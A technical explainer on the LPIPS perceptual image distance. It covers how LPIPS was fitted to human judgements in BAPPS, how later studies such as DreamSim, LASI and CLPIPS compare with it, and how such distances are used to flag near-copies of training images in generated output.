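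Each worker judged 160 distorted pairs and 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise added. Workers answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs and 70.4% of the checks. Since identical pairs made up 80% of the checks, workers must have called roughly one identical pair in eight "different", even if they spotted every noisy one. The data therefore contain a fair amount of human error, even though the test has a correct answer.

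### From choices to weights

Zhang and colleagues used a second, tiny neural network, $\mathcal G$, to predict the workers' choices from LPIPS distances. For each training example, the program calculates the LPIPS distances $d_0$ from $x$ to $x_0$ and $d_1$ from $x$ to $x_1$. It passes both to $\mathcal G$, which has two layers of 32 units and a single output between 0 and 1. The output is the predicted probability that a person picks $x_1$.

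The program compares this prediction with the answers using the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for badly placed confidence:

$$\mathcal L=-h\log \mathcal G(d_0,d_1)-(1-h)\log\bigl(1-\mathcal G(d_0,d_1)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if both workers picked $x_1$, 0 if both picked $x_0$ and 0.5 if they split. Suppose $\mathcal G$ outputs 0.9. If both workers picked $x_1$, the loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If both picked $x_0$, it is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. If they split, it is about 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5. The loss therefore pushes $\mathcal G$ towards 0 or 1 when the workers agree and towards 0.5 when they split.

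After each batch of 50 examples, the program adjusts the channel weights and $\mathcal G$ together to reduce the loss, while the backbone stays frozen. It then resets any negative channel weight to zero. Training takes ten passes over the training set, or about 30,000 updates, and the adjustments shrink steadily over the last five passes.

The team also tried a simpler loss that pushes $d_0$ and $d_1$ apart by a fixed margin, but it worked less well. A fixed margin treats every gap alike, whereas people may easily see the difference between a light blur and a medium one but struggle to compare two badly distorted patches. $\mathcal G$ can learn such patterns because it takes both distances as input.

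$\mathcal G$ is used only during fitting, and the released program returns only the distance. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2025), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, criticise this kind of network as a black box. They instead estimate how people would answer for any pair of distances, using the answers people gave on examples with similar pairs. For judging distance measures, this method is easier to interpret and about ten times faster to fit, but it makes little difference to LPIPS's score. Picking the patch with the smaller distance agreed with 69.4% of BAPPS test answers, compared with 68.9% for their estimate and 70.0% for a small network, whose score varied by about a point between runs.

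### Which weights end at zero

Resetting negative weights is why about half of AlexNet's channels have no effect on the score. The share is highest in the early layers:

| AlexNet layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at zero | 79.7% | 71.4% | 56.8% | 46.5% | 27.7% |
| Channels that still count | 13 of 64 | 55 of 192 | 166 of 384 | 137 of 256 | 185 of 256 |

A channel can have a zero weight even if people can see what it responds to. For example, if two channels respond to nearly the same thing, training may raise one weight and push the other below zero to fine-tune the balance, and the reset then removes the second channel. The percentages also don't give each layer's share of the distance, because the surviving weights differ in size. They do show that LPIPS discards most of the backbone's finest-grained measurements, which have receptive fields 11 pixels wide.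 For copy detection, that is probably harmless when a copy has picked up some grain, but unhelpful when two similar pictures differ only in small details.

### Lin, tune and scratch

Zhang and colleagues call the procedure described so far "lin", for linear. It learns one weight per channel and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. The official package uses this version by default, and papers that report LPIPS scores usually use it too.

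The team also trained two versions in which training adjusts every filter as well as the channel weights. With VGG, whose filters take up 58.9 megabytes, that means adjusting roughly 14.7 million numbers. "Tune" starts from the same pretrained classifier. "Scratch" starts from random values, so it learns only from BAPPS.

### Scoring a program against people who disagree

The five workers who judged a test example often disagreed, so the team gave partial credit. If four chose $x_0$ and one chose $x_1$, a program scores 0.8 for giving $x_0$ the smaller distance and 0.2 for giving $x_1$ the smaller distance. A tie between the distances scores 0.5, as shown by the formula in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025). Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

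The human score needs its own rule, since a typical person doesn't always side with the majority. If a fraction $p$ of people choose one patch, then a random person chooses it with probability $p$ and agrees with a fraction $p$ of the answers. With probability $1-p$ the person chooses the other patch and agrees with a fraction $1-p$. The expected score is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A four-to-one split gives a score of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, a three-to-two split gives 0.52, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Under this rule, people scored 73.9% over the six test sets.

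A program can score higher than the human figure, because it can always choose the answer most workers chose. In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) put the highest possible score on BAPPS at 79.7% and calculate the human score as 73.1%. Those two numbers imply that workers were unanimous on about a third of the test examples, split four to one on another third and three to two on the rest.

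The human score of 73.9% is also somewhat inflated. Its formula is equivalent to drawing two of the five answers at random, with a one-in-five chance of drawing the same person's answer twice, which always counts as agreement. Removing those cases gives (0.739 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 67.4% as the rate at which two different workers agreed. The 73.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a program could still improve, and five answers per example are too few to determine the real limit very precisely.

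### The 2018 results

The scores below are percentages of agreement with the workers' answers. The distortion column averages two test sets and the real-program column averages four.

| Method | Distortions | Real programs | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
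| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, lin | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, scratch | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| AlexNet, tune | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |

The human score on BAPPS depends on which test sets are averaged, so a newer measure should be compared with the human score for the same sets. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the human ceiling as 83%, which fits the distortion sets but is about nine points too high for all six sets.

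Most of LPIPS's advantage over older measures comes from the trained network itself. Uncalibrated AlexNet, with every channel weight set to 1, beats pixel distance by 5.7 points, and fitting the weights to 302,800 human judgements adds another 0.9. On real programs, fitting adds 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet and 1.5 for VGG. Across the three networks and four kinds of real program, fitting raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was AlexNet on enlarged photographs, which fell from 71.7% to 71.5%.

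Some researchers have decided that the gain from the learned weights isn't worth having. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which deals with classifiers that fail on subtly altered pictures, uses LPIPS without these weights, partly to avoid needing a set of human judgements. In copy detection too, LPIPS mostly compares the features a classifier extracts from two images, with a small adjustment to fit human judgements.

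Calibrated AlexNet has a larger advantage over pixel distance on ordinary distortions, which include shifts and warps, than on distortions made by networks. It scores 73.9% against 59.9% on ordinary distortions, and 83.4% against 77.8% on network-made ones. The larger gap on ordinary distortions fits pixel distance's trouble with the shifted picture of Einstein.

Tuning the whole network worked well on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, where VGG scored 81.4%, close to the human score of 82.6%. But on the outputs of real image-processing programs, tuned AlexNet scored only 64.3%, below both the lin version (65.3%) and the untouched classifier (65.0%). Tuned SqueezeNet and VGG still beat their untouched versions there, but not their lin versions.

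Tuning probably let the network specialise in the 425 distortions in BAPPS and lose some of the general knowledge it had gained from classifying photographs. The lin version can't do that, because it can only turn existing channels up or down. But this can't be the full explanation, because the scratch version of AlexNet learned only from BAPPS and scored 65.2% on real programs, nearly a point better than the tuned one. The team reports the result as a surprise and doesn't test a cause. The gaps are also small, and VGG's 0.1-point gap is too small to mean anything.

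### What the 0.928 correlation supports

To find out whether the forced choices reflected more than workers' preferences, the team also scored each method on the JND test. They sorted the pairs by distance, smallest first, and checked whether the pairs that people mistook for identical came near the top. The score is mean average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at each point down the list. Precision is the share of answers so far that were "same", and recall is the share of all "same" answers reached so far.

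Across methods with AlexNet-like designs, the 2AFC and JND scores had a correlation of 0.928, so methods that better predicted which patch people would choose also tended to better predict which differences people would miss. This is good evidence that the forced choices measured something real about how visible a change is, since workers in the JND test had little chance to choose which aspect of the images to judge by.

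The 0.928 figure is a correlation across methods, in which each data point is one method's average scores on the two tests. It is not the accuracy of LPIPS, or a correlation between LPIPS distances and human answers. Both tests used the same two families of distortion, so the correlation is not evidence about pairs that differ in other ways, such as two photographs of different dogs.

### No distance that means "copy"

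The patches in BAPPS are altered versions of one another, so nearly all the pairs would count as copies in copy detection, though some are badly damaged. The training data contain no unrelated pairs and no style copies. LPIPS learned to rank degrees of damage, and the fitting did not require it to place unrelated pictures further apart than a photograph and a badly damaged copy of it. It often does so anyway because of the classifier it is built on.

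The loss doesn't fix the scale of the distances either. Multiplying every channel weight by ten would make all the distances ten times larger, and $\mathcal G$ could adjust its own weights to make practically the same predictions. The scores in the table above wouldn't change, because they depend only on which of two distances is smaller. JND scores wouldn't change either, because they depend only on the order of the pairs when sorted by distance. Each position in that order is a possible threshold, and the area under the curve combines all of them without choosing one.

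The BAPPS workers never compared changes made to different pictures. To put different pictures on a common scale, *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) adds trials in which people see two versions of one picture and two versions of another, and say which pair differs more. In BAPPS, the only link between pictures is that they all share the same channel weights and the same $\mathcal G$. That encourages some consistency, but a distance of 0.2 between two patches of grass and a distance of 0.2 between two patches of a face need not look equally large to a person.

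The JND answers come closest to giving a usable threshold, since they record where people stop noticing a difference. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) derives a threshold from a database of image ratings by fitting a curve for the chance that a person notices a change and taking the level at which that chance reaches 75%. The same method could be applied to LPIPS distances and the JND pairs, but the result would be far too strict for finding copies. Workers answered "different" for 72.1% of the distorted pairs, and many of those pairs would still pass as near-copies. Setting a threshold for copying requires pairs that people have labelled as copies or non-copies, and BAPPS has none.

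## Do later tests of human judgement support LPIPS?

Later tests support LPIPS as a measure of visible damage, but less so as a measure of how alike two generated images look. When people choose which of two damaged versions of a picture looks closer to the original, LPIPS usually gives that version the smaller distance. Generated images can also differ in pose, layout and subject, and newer measures match people's judgements of these images more often than LPIPS does. People also agree less about such images, because their answers can depend on whether they are comparing colour, pose or something else.

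### Whole generated images

For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements on whole images generated by Stable Diffusion. The prompts took the form "An image of a ...", with category names from several labelled photo datasets. They grouped the images into 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two others from the same prompt, so all three show the same kind of thing but may differ in viewpoint, pose, colour, shape or number of objects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of the two was more similar to the reference.

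To get quick judgements that everyone shares, the team ran up to ten rounds of voting and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. This left 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes. They also included questions where one option was the reference itself and the other came from a different prompt, and discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of workers who got at least one of these wrong. The resulting dataset is called NIGHTS.

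*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* reports that LPIPS picks the same image as the workers on 76.4% of NIGHTS triplets, compared with 50% for guessing. DreamSim, the measure that Fu and colleagues fitted to these judgements, gets 96.2%.

LPIPS does worse on NIGHTS than on BAPPS relative to the best possible score, although its raw score is higher on NIGHTS. The same comparison gives it 68.4% on BAPPS. The best possible score is 100% on NIGHTS, where every triplet has a unanimous answer, but only about 80% on BAPPS, where workers often split. LPIPS therefore gets about 53% of the way from guessing to the best possible score on NIGHTS, and about 61% on BAPPS. DreamSim is level with LPIPS on BAPPS, at 68.3%, and far ahead on NIGHTS.

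DreamSim runs an image through three large vision networks, joins their outputs into one long list of numbers and takes the cosine distance between two such lists. Fitting it to NIGHTS changed only about 0.67% of each network's parameters. The three networks together scored 90.8% before any fitting, so most of DreamSim's lead comes from what they had already learned, and only a small part comes from training on the same kind of triplet as the test.

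Fu and colleagues also used each measure to search a collection of 30,000 images for the closest matches to a given picture. The matches from LPIPS tended to share low-level properties such as background colour. This fits the way LPIPS averages over the frame, which gives a large plain background more weight than a small subject. In one search, of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of everyday objects, people preferred DreamSim's matches 36.8% of the time. They preferred matches from LPIPS or DISTS, another measure that compares a network's inner layers, about 15% of the time combined.

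NIGHTS leaves out four-fifths of the original triplets, including all those on which workers gave conflicting judgements. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, kept triplets on which workers disagreed. They generated images from 500 prompts written by real users, using three newer models, and had five workers judge each of 1,500 triplets per model. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each measure picked the same image as most workers.

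| Measure | Stable Diffusion XL | Imagen | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 55.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 68.6 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| DreamSim | 75.0 | 77.3 | 77.9 |

DreamSim leads LPIPS by about 6 points on average here, compared with 20 on NIGHTS. NIGHTS probably exaggerates the difference, since it contains only clear-cut cases of the kind DreamSim was trained on. LPIPS is about 11 points ahead of pixel distance, so it still carries a good deal of information about how people see generated images.

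*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), which scores generated images by how close they are to a target, excludes LPIPS on the grounds that it diverges from human judgement. The paper cites the DreamSim study for this claim, so its decision adds no new evidence.

### Would a better classifier help?

Later classifiers recognise objects far more accurately than AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. If LPIPS works because its backbone learned to recognise objects, a more accurate backbone should give distances that match human judgement better.

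In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested this on 722 networks. They trained the networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels square, the size of a BAPPS patch, and varied depth, width, training time and other settings. They then scored each network's unweighted distance on BAPPS.

Networks that classified more photographs correctly gave better distances, but only up to an accuracy of 20% to 40%. Above that, higher accuracy went with worse distances. ResNet-18, a fairly small network by modern standards, classified 52.0% of photographs correctly and scored 68.5% on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2%. AlexNet scored 68.9% on BAPPS, higher than every modern network trained with its standard settings.

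The same pattern appears within a single network when training time varies. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, scored 68.2% after full training, but 69.7% when the team stopped training after a few passes over the photographs. These differences are small, but so is the gap between an untrained network, which scores 64.3%, and people, who score 73.9%.

These results only partly fit the usual explanation for why LPIPS works, which is that a classifier learns to ignore the same small changes that people overlook. Some training clearly helps, but none of the explanations that Kumar and colleagues tested accounted for the drop in BAPPS score with further training. They tested whether the network learns to ignore too much, including damage that people can still see, by measuring the gap between the distances it gives to the better and the worse of two patches. In a 200-layer ResNet, that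 gap stayed about the same while the BAPPS score fell. They also looked at whether the strong classifiers relied more on fine detail, or suffered from having to tell apart too many similar categories.

The team also tried averaging each channel over the whole patch, instead of comparing position by position as LPIPS does. This raised the score of a six-layer ResNet on BAPPS from 69.1% to 69.7%. With early stopping as well, it reached 70.2%, equal to the AlexNet that Zhang and colleagues had trained from scratch on human judgements. A measure can therefore score better on BAPPS by ignoring where things are in the image. A copy detector that did this would give a small distance to two pictures with similar textures in different arrangements, even though layout is part of what makes an image a near-copy.

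### Similar scores without a neural network

Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, reached almost the same BAPPS score with no training and no neural network. Their measure is called LASI, and it describes each pixel by how its neighbours predict it:

1. Take 12 nearby values that come before the pixel when reading the image row by row.
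2. Find the 12 multipliers that best predict a value from its neighbours, judging by how well they work on the earlier part of the image. Errors close to the pixel count most.
3. Use those 12 multipliers as the pixel's description.
4. Do the same for the other image, take the straight-line distance between the two descriptions of each pixel and average over all pixels.

In a smooth sky, the best multipliers amount to copying the neighbours, while in striped fabric they depend on the direction and spacing of the stripes. The multipliers therefore describe local texture, and blur or noise changes them.

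LASI averages 68.4% over the six BAPPS test sets, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance, 68.9% for AlexNet without learned weights and 69.8% for AlexNet with them. The results are more mixed on the test of whether people notice a change at all, where LASI beats LPIPS on ordinary distortions (55.9 to 51.9) but loses on distortions made by neural networks (63.2 to 67.9).

LASI does well on BAPPS without any information about objects. A good distance for small damaged patches can come from training on object recognition or from describing local texture. A good BAPPS score is therefore weak evidence that LPIPS responds to what a picture shows.

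Severo and colleagues also compared the two measures by altering an image so that one measure's score changed as much as possible while the other's stayed fixed. Each measure exposed failures in the other, which suggests that they have different weaknesses and that combining them could help.

### Damaged versions of the same picture

LPIPS agrees best with human judgement when people compare versions of one picture. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared LPIPS with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The researchers showed the model an original and two reconstructions, then asked it to describe the flaws in each reconstruction and rate which was closer to the original on a scale from −5 to 5.

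LPIPS and Gemini, which had no special training for the task, were practically tied on BAPPS, at 69.6% and 69.4%. The team then collected human judgements on 5,401 sets of compressed images, on which LPIPS scored 92.3% and Gemini 83.8%. One person's answer matched the other people's only 72.2% of the time, because many of the compressed images were so close to the original that individual answers were noisy. Gemini also had trouble with such pairs, and sometimes changed its answer when the team swapped the order of the two reconstructions.

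This is encouraging for ranking versions of a source image by how faithful they are, which is one part of copy detection. But like BAPPS, the test included no unrelated pictures.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* includes a test that covers more kinds of difference. The team collected 1,127 triplets, each with a reference image and the outputs of two programs, drawn from a set of 17. Workers said which output was closer to the reference in a named respect, such as texture detail or lighting. The vision-language models in the table were told which respect to judge and rated each output against the reference from 0 to 10. LPIPS and DreamSim gave the same distance for a pair whatever the respect. The figures are percentages of agreement with the workers.

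| Task | LPIPS | DreamSim | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a photographed scene from a new viewpoint | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Placing a person in a new background | 69.4 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 66.5 |
| Editing a photograph on instruction | 62.2 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Building a 3D object from one image | 65.9 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| All four | 69.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.7 |

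Two workers agreed about 89% of the time across the whole set, so every method in the table falls well short of people. (Newer versions of both vision-language models have come out since.)

LPIPS matches the best of them on the first task, where the reference is a real photograph taken from the same viewpoint as the outputs, so the pictures line up and differ mainly in sharpness, detail and colour. In the last task, the programs' camera angles don't match the reference. LPIPS assigns a large distance to a turned object even if the object itself is right, and it falls ten points behind DreamSim. A generated image that reproduces a source in the same position is more like the first case, and one that shows the same object from another angle is more like the last.

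### When the answer depends on the viewer

The main dataset in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* has about 24,000 image triplets and more than a million votes. It separates the judgements that people share from those that depend on what they look for. A language model wrote three variations of each prompt so that no image would be the odd one out in every respect. For example, in three pictures of a golden retriever in a park, one might show the dog lying down, another an overcast sky and the third autumn trees. Workers then chose the odd one out for each aspect in turn, and once overall.

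| Method | Agreement with workers, all questions | Agreement, overall question only |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the aspect, reached 58.4% on all the questions, and a vision-language model that the team trained on these judgements reached 64.7%. Two workers agreed 67.5% of the time.

LPIPS could not have done well on all the questions, because it gives each pair of images one distance and so always picks the same odd one out, while the right answer changes from aspect to aspect. DreamSim has the same limit. On the overall question, which is a fairer test of a single distance, LPIPS trails DreamSim by 11 points.

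The workers' own figure was 67.5%, so naming the aspect did not remove the disagreement. Two people can look at the same three dogs, think only about pose and still choose differently. The gap between this and the compression results partly reflects difficulty, but also the kind of question. Most people agree on which version of a picture has lost more detail when the difference is large enough to see, but whether a shared pose makes two pictures more alike than a shared colour scheme depends on what the comparison is for.

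Copy detection has a specific standard for comparing images, since a near-copy must share its source's content and layout. But none of the workers in these studies judged images by that standard, so their answers cannot show how well LPIPS separates near-copies from style copies.

### Refitting LPIPS to people's rankings

If LPIPS weighs the wrong things for generated images, one remedy is to refit its weights to more suitable judgements. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLPIPS* with 20 people. Each person tried to recreate 10 target images, rewriting a prompt ten times for each, then ranked the ten results from most to least similar to the target. This produced 200 rankings of ten images.

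The team kept AlexNet fixed and adjusted only the weights that combine its activations into a distance. For two images in a ranking, the training penalised the weights unless the image that the person ranked as more similar was closer to the target by at least 0.03:

$$\mathcal L=\max\{0,\ d(\text{target},\text{better})-d(\text{target},\text{worse})+0.03\}$$

They measured the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. If there are $n$ items and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, then

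$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical orderings, and 0 means no relation. Suppose a person ranks four images A, B, C, D and a program ranks them A, D, B, C. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so their squares add up to 6 and $\rho$ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Ordinary LPIPS scored 0.432 against the human rankings, about as good as the program in that example. Refitting the weights raised this to 0.524. A second measure, which also has a maximum of 1 and checks whether the actual ranks match, rose from 0.60 to 0.68. A lot of disagreement remained, perhaps because the AlexNet activations were still the same.

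Trinh and colleagues fitted one set of CLPIPS weights to the rankings of all 20 people. The measure can therefore capture what those people had in common, but not individual differences, such as one person caring about colour and another about shape, even though the paper's title calls it personalised. The team also say they have not directly tested the new weights on unseen images, so some of the gain may be specific to the pictures in the study.

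### What a score means in words

Human similarity ratings make a distance easier to interpret. Tang and colleagues collected such ratings for generated images, but to interpret DreamSim distances rather than LPIPS. Three workers rated each of 1,500 pairs of images generated from the same prompt, on a scale from "not similar at all" to "the same", and the team used the median rating.

To get a score between 0 and 1, the team generated a sample of 10,000 pairs for each image model and worked out where a new pair's distance fell among them:

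$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{number of sample pairs with a distance no larger than this one}}{\text{number of sample pairs}}$$

If 1,200 of the 10,000 sample pairs are at least as close as the new pair, its score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The team then searched for the cut-offs that best reproduced the workers' ratings:

| Score | Level of similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1 | High |
| 0.4 to 0.85 | Medium |
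| 0.2 to 0.4 | Low |
| Below 0.2 | None |

These cut-offs matched the workers' rating for 78% of pairs, close to the 80% that individual people achieved. The method would also work with LPIPS, given new ratings and a new sample.

The cut-offs do not apply to LPIPS distances. The team set them on scores made by ranking DreamSim distances and reversing the order, so a score of 0.2 means that two images have almost nothing in common, whereas an LPIPS distance of 0.2 would suggest that they are fairly close. The scores also depend on the sample, since the same distance could rank differently among pairs from another image model.

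Pairs at the "high" level typically share composition, artistic style and details such as trees in the same place, as two outputs from one prompt often do, so "high" doesn't necessarily mean that one image is a copy of the other. The workers' scale had a top rating for images that were the same, but they used it mostly for attention-check questions, so the team merged it with "very similar". People can interpret the resulting scale, but it has no separate level for near-copies.

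## How is a distance turned into a near-copy flag?

An LPIPS distance describes one pair of images, but someone checking a generated image for copying usually has only half of the pair. The source image, if there is one, could be any of millions. A full check therefore has seven steps:

1. Assemble a reference set of possible source images.
2. For each generated image, search the reference set for a few candidate sources.
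3. Bring the generated image and each candidate to the same size and framing.
4. Compute the LPIPS distance for each of these pairs.
5. Keep the smallest distance and the candidate that gave it.
6. Flag the pair if the distance is below the threshold.
7. Look at the flagged pairs and decide which are near-copies.

### What each step can get wrong

A program can't flag a copy if the source is missing from the reference set. In an example from Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion generated Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, which was among the 600 million images on which the model finished its training but not among the 12 million that the team searched. Most people would recognise *The Scream* without a search, but a copy of an obscure photograph from outside the 12 million would have gone unnoticed.

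When a model's training data are private, outsiders can't assemble the right reference set and have to use a stand-in. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, for example, compares 2,500 outputs from each of two art generators with 2,500 human artworks, though the generators were trained on far more.

Duplicates in the reference set can push the true source off the list of candidates. Somepalli and colleagues show an output whose ten closest matches were all copies of one training image. This is harmless if that image is the source, but if it merely resembles the output, a program that keeps five candidates will keep five copies of the wrong image.

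The distance from a generated image to its closest match also depends on the size of the reference set. The closest of ten million images is usually closer than the closest of ten thousand, even if the model copied nothing, because a larger set is more likely to contain a chance resemblance. A threshold that works well on a small set may therefore produce many more false flags on a large one. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) corrects for set size when comparing outputs with a training set and a smaller set of unseen data.

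The candidate search can also miss the true source before the program computes any LPIPS distance. This can happen if the search compares each output only with the training image whose caption served as the prompt, as Nasr and colleagues did for Google's image generator Imagen. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 captions from the reference set, and about 170 outputs closely matched some training image. None of those outputs matched the image its caption came from.

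LPIPS can't flag a near-copy if the search misses its source. Suppose the search includes the true source among its candidates for 90% of near-copies, and LPIPS flags 95% of those. The whole check then finds 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of near-copies, and no LPIPS threshold could raise that above 90%.

Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops, so matching the framing can take many attempts. A photograph 768 pixels wide and 512 high has 257 possible square crops, so checking them all takes 257 distances for that one candidate, or 514 if the model also trained on mirrored images. Trying every eighth position cuts 257 to 33, but the best match may then be misaligned by a few pixels. Each extra attempt also raises the chance that an unrelated pair gets a low distance.

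The candidate with the smallest LPIPS distance may not be the true source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, five candidates had LPIPS distances of 0.349, 0.503, 0.447, 0.342 and 0.355 from a generated image. The fourth is the closest, 0.007 closer than the first. But DreamSim, SSCD (a network trained for copy detection that turns each image into one short vector) and the team's own detector all rank the first highest, and the team considers it the most faithful match. It is therefore safer to show the reviewer all the close candidates.

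The threshold sets the balance between false flags and missed copies. People can remove false flags by looking at the flagged pairs, but they can't find missed copies unless they also look at some unflagged pairs. Checking also takes time. With 175 million outputs, as in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, a program that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 leaves 17,500 false flags to check. People may also disagree about borderline pairs.

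### Why another method usually finds the candidates

In principle, LPIPS could do the search as well. A program could store the rescaled, weighted activations of every reference image as one long list and look for the closest list. The trouble is the length of the lists. For an image 224 pixels square, VGG's five layers give

$$3{,}211{,}264+1{,}605{,}632+802{,}816+401{,}408+100{,}352=6{,}121{,}472$$

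numbers. AlexNet gives 484,992. An SSCD vector has a few hundred, as do many other vectors that researchers use for image search. The table shows the storage needed at four bytes per number, with a 512-number vector for comparison.

| Reference images | LPIPS with VGG | LPIPS with AlexNet | 512-number vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.5 MB | 1.9 MB | 2 KB |
| 1 million | 24.5 TB | 1.9 TB | 2 GB |
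| 12 million | 294 TB | 23 TB | 25 GB |
| 160 million | 3,918 TB | 310 TB | 328 GB |
| 2 billion | 48,972 TB | 3,880 TB | 4.1 TB |

A laptop can hold the short vectors for 12 million images in memory or on disk, while the VGG lists for the same images would fill about fifteen 20-terabyte hard drives. The VGG list for one image is 40 times as long as the image's list of pixel values, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

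The time for each comparison grows in the same proportion. Comparing one output with a million reference images takes about 6.1 trillion subtractions with VGG, 485 billion with AlexNet and 512 million with the short vectors. A program can recompute the lists instead of storing them, but it then has to run the network on the whole reference set for each new batch of outputs.

Two-thirds of the numbers in the AlexNet list belong to channels with zero weight, so a program can drop them and keep 161,892. The remaining list is still more than 300 times as long as the short vector, so it makes more sense to use short vectors to find a handful of candidates and compute LPIPS only for those.

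Tiny images need much less storage and computation. AlexNet produces only 5,760 numbers for an image 32 pixels square and 31,872 for one 64 pixels square. The lists for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs fit in about 1.2 GB, so LPIPS can search a set like that by itself.

### How researchers have searched for copied training images

Somepalli and colleagues searched for copies by comparing image vectors. They tested ten networks, including SSCD and DINO, which learned from images without labels. A program usually compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The team noted that this method has a weakness when an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. The output's vector should be close to both photographs' vectors, but it can't be very close to both if they are far from each other.

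To get round this, they also split each vector into chunks, compared matching chunks and kept the highest score. Each DINO chunk mainly describes one part of the picture, so a copied car can score highly even if the rest of the scene is new. On Stable Diffusion's outputs, SSCD and chunked DINO often flagged the same images, but DINO's matches were more varied and less alike pixel by pixel.

Nasr and colleagues used pixel distance without searching the training set for every output. They generated 500 images from each prompt and looked for groups of at least ten near-identical ones, reasoning that a model with a fresh random start each time should rarely produce the same picture repeatedly. Plain pixel distance grouped many unrelated images because they all had grey backgrounds. The team therefore cut each image into 16 tiles, measured the distance between matching tiles and kept the largest,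 so two images counted as alike only if every pair of matching tiles was alike.

They chose prompts whose training images appeared many times in the training set, since models are more likely to memorise those images. Finding the duplicates by pixel distance would have meant comparing about 12.8 quadrillion pairs among 160 million images. They instead compared vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reducing each image from 786,432 numbers to 512.

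Webster, Simon and colleagues compressed their data much further in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023). LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. The team reduced each CLIP vector from 1,024 numbers to 128, split it into a few pieces, and replaced each piece with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 stock patterns. One version used four pieces per vector, so the codes for two billion images took about 8 GB.

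That version found 682 million duplicates. When the team checked a sample against the uncompressed CLIP vectors, about 91% were correct. The work took several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Webster and colleagues also took 100 of the most duplicated images, generated nine images from each caption and found several new near-copies by eye.

*Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking every output against a full corpus of copyrighted images soon becomes infeasible. That seems too pessimistic about the search, given what Webster and colleagues managed on one machine. Accuracy is probably the harder problem, since an index that finds exact duplicates well may still miss generated near-copies.

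Researchers still use all of these approaches. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses pixel distance, which is practical because its models trained on only 4,096 images. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares 100,000 outputs with 50,000 training images by pixel distance, then checks the suspicious outputs using 2,048-number vectors from a neural network. This is the same two-stage design as a vector search followed by LPIPS.

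### Recent studies that use LPIPS for this

The clearest example of using LPIPS for the whole search is *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025), which tested how much training data a model needs before it stops copying. For each of several datasets, the researchers trained 38 models on sets ranging from two images to the full collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on.

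For CIFAR-10 and for photographs of churches, the team used LPIPS with the AlexNet backbone to measure the distance from each output to its nearest neighbour in the model's entire training set. That set held up to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or 126,227 church images. No source could be missing from it, and framing wasn't a problem because the team had already cropped and shrunk the church photographs to 64 pixels square for training. They chose thresholds from histograms of the distances and checked borderline images by eye. On both datasets, copying began to fall at around 2,000 training images and had levelled off by around 16,000.

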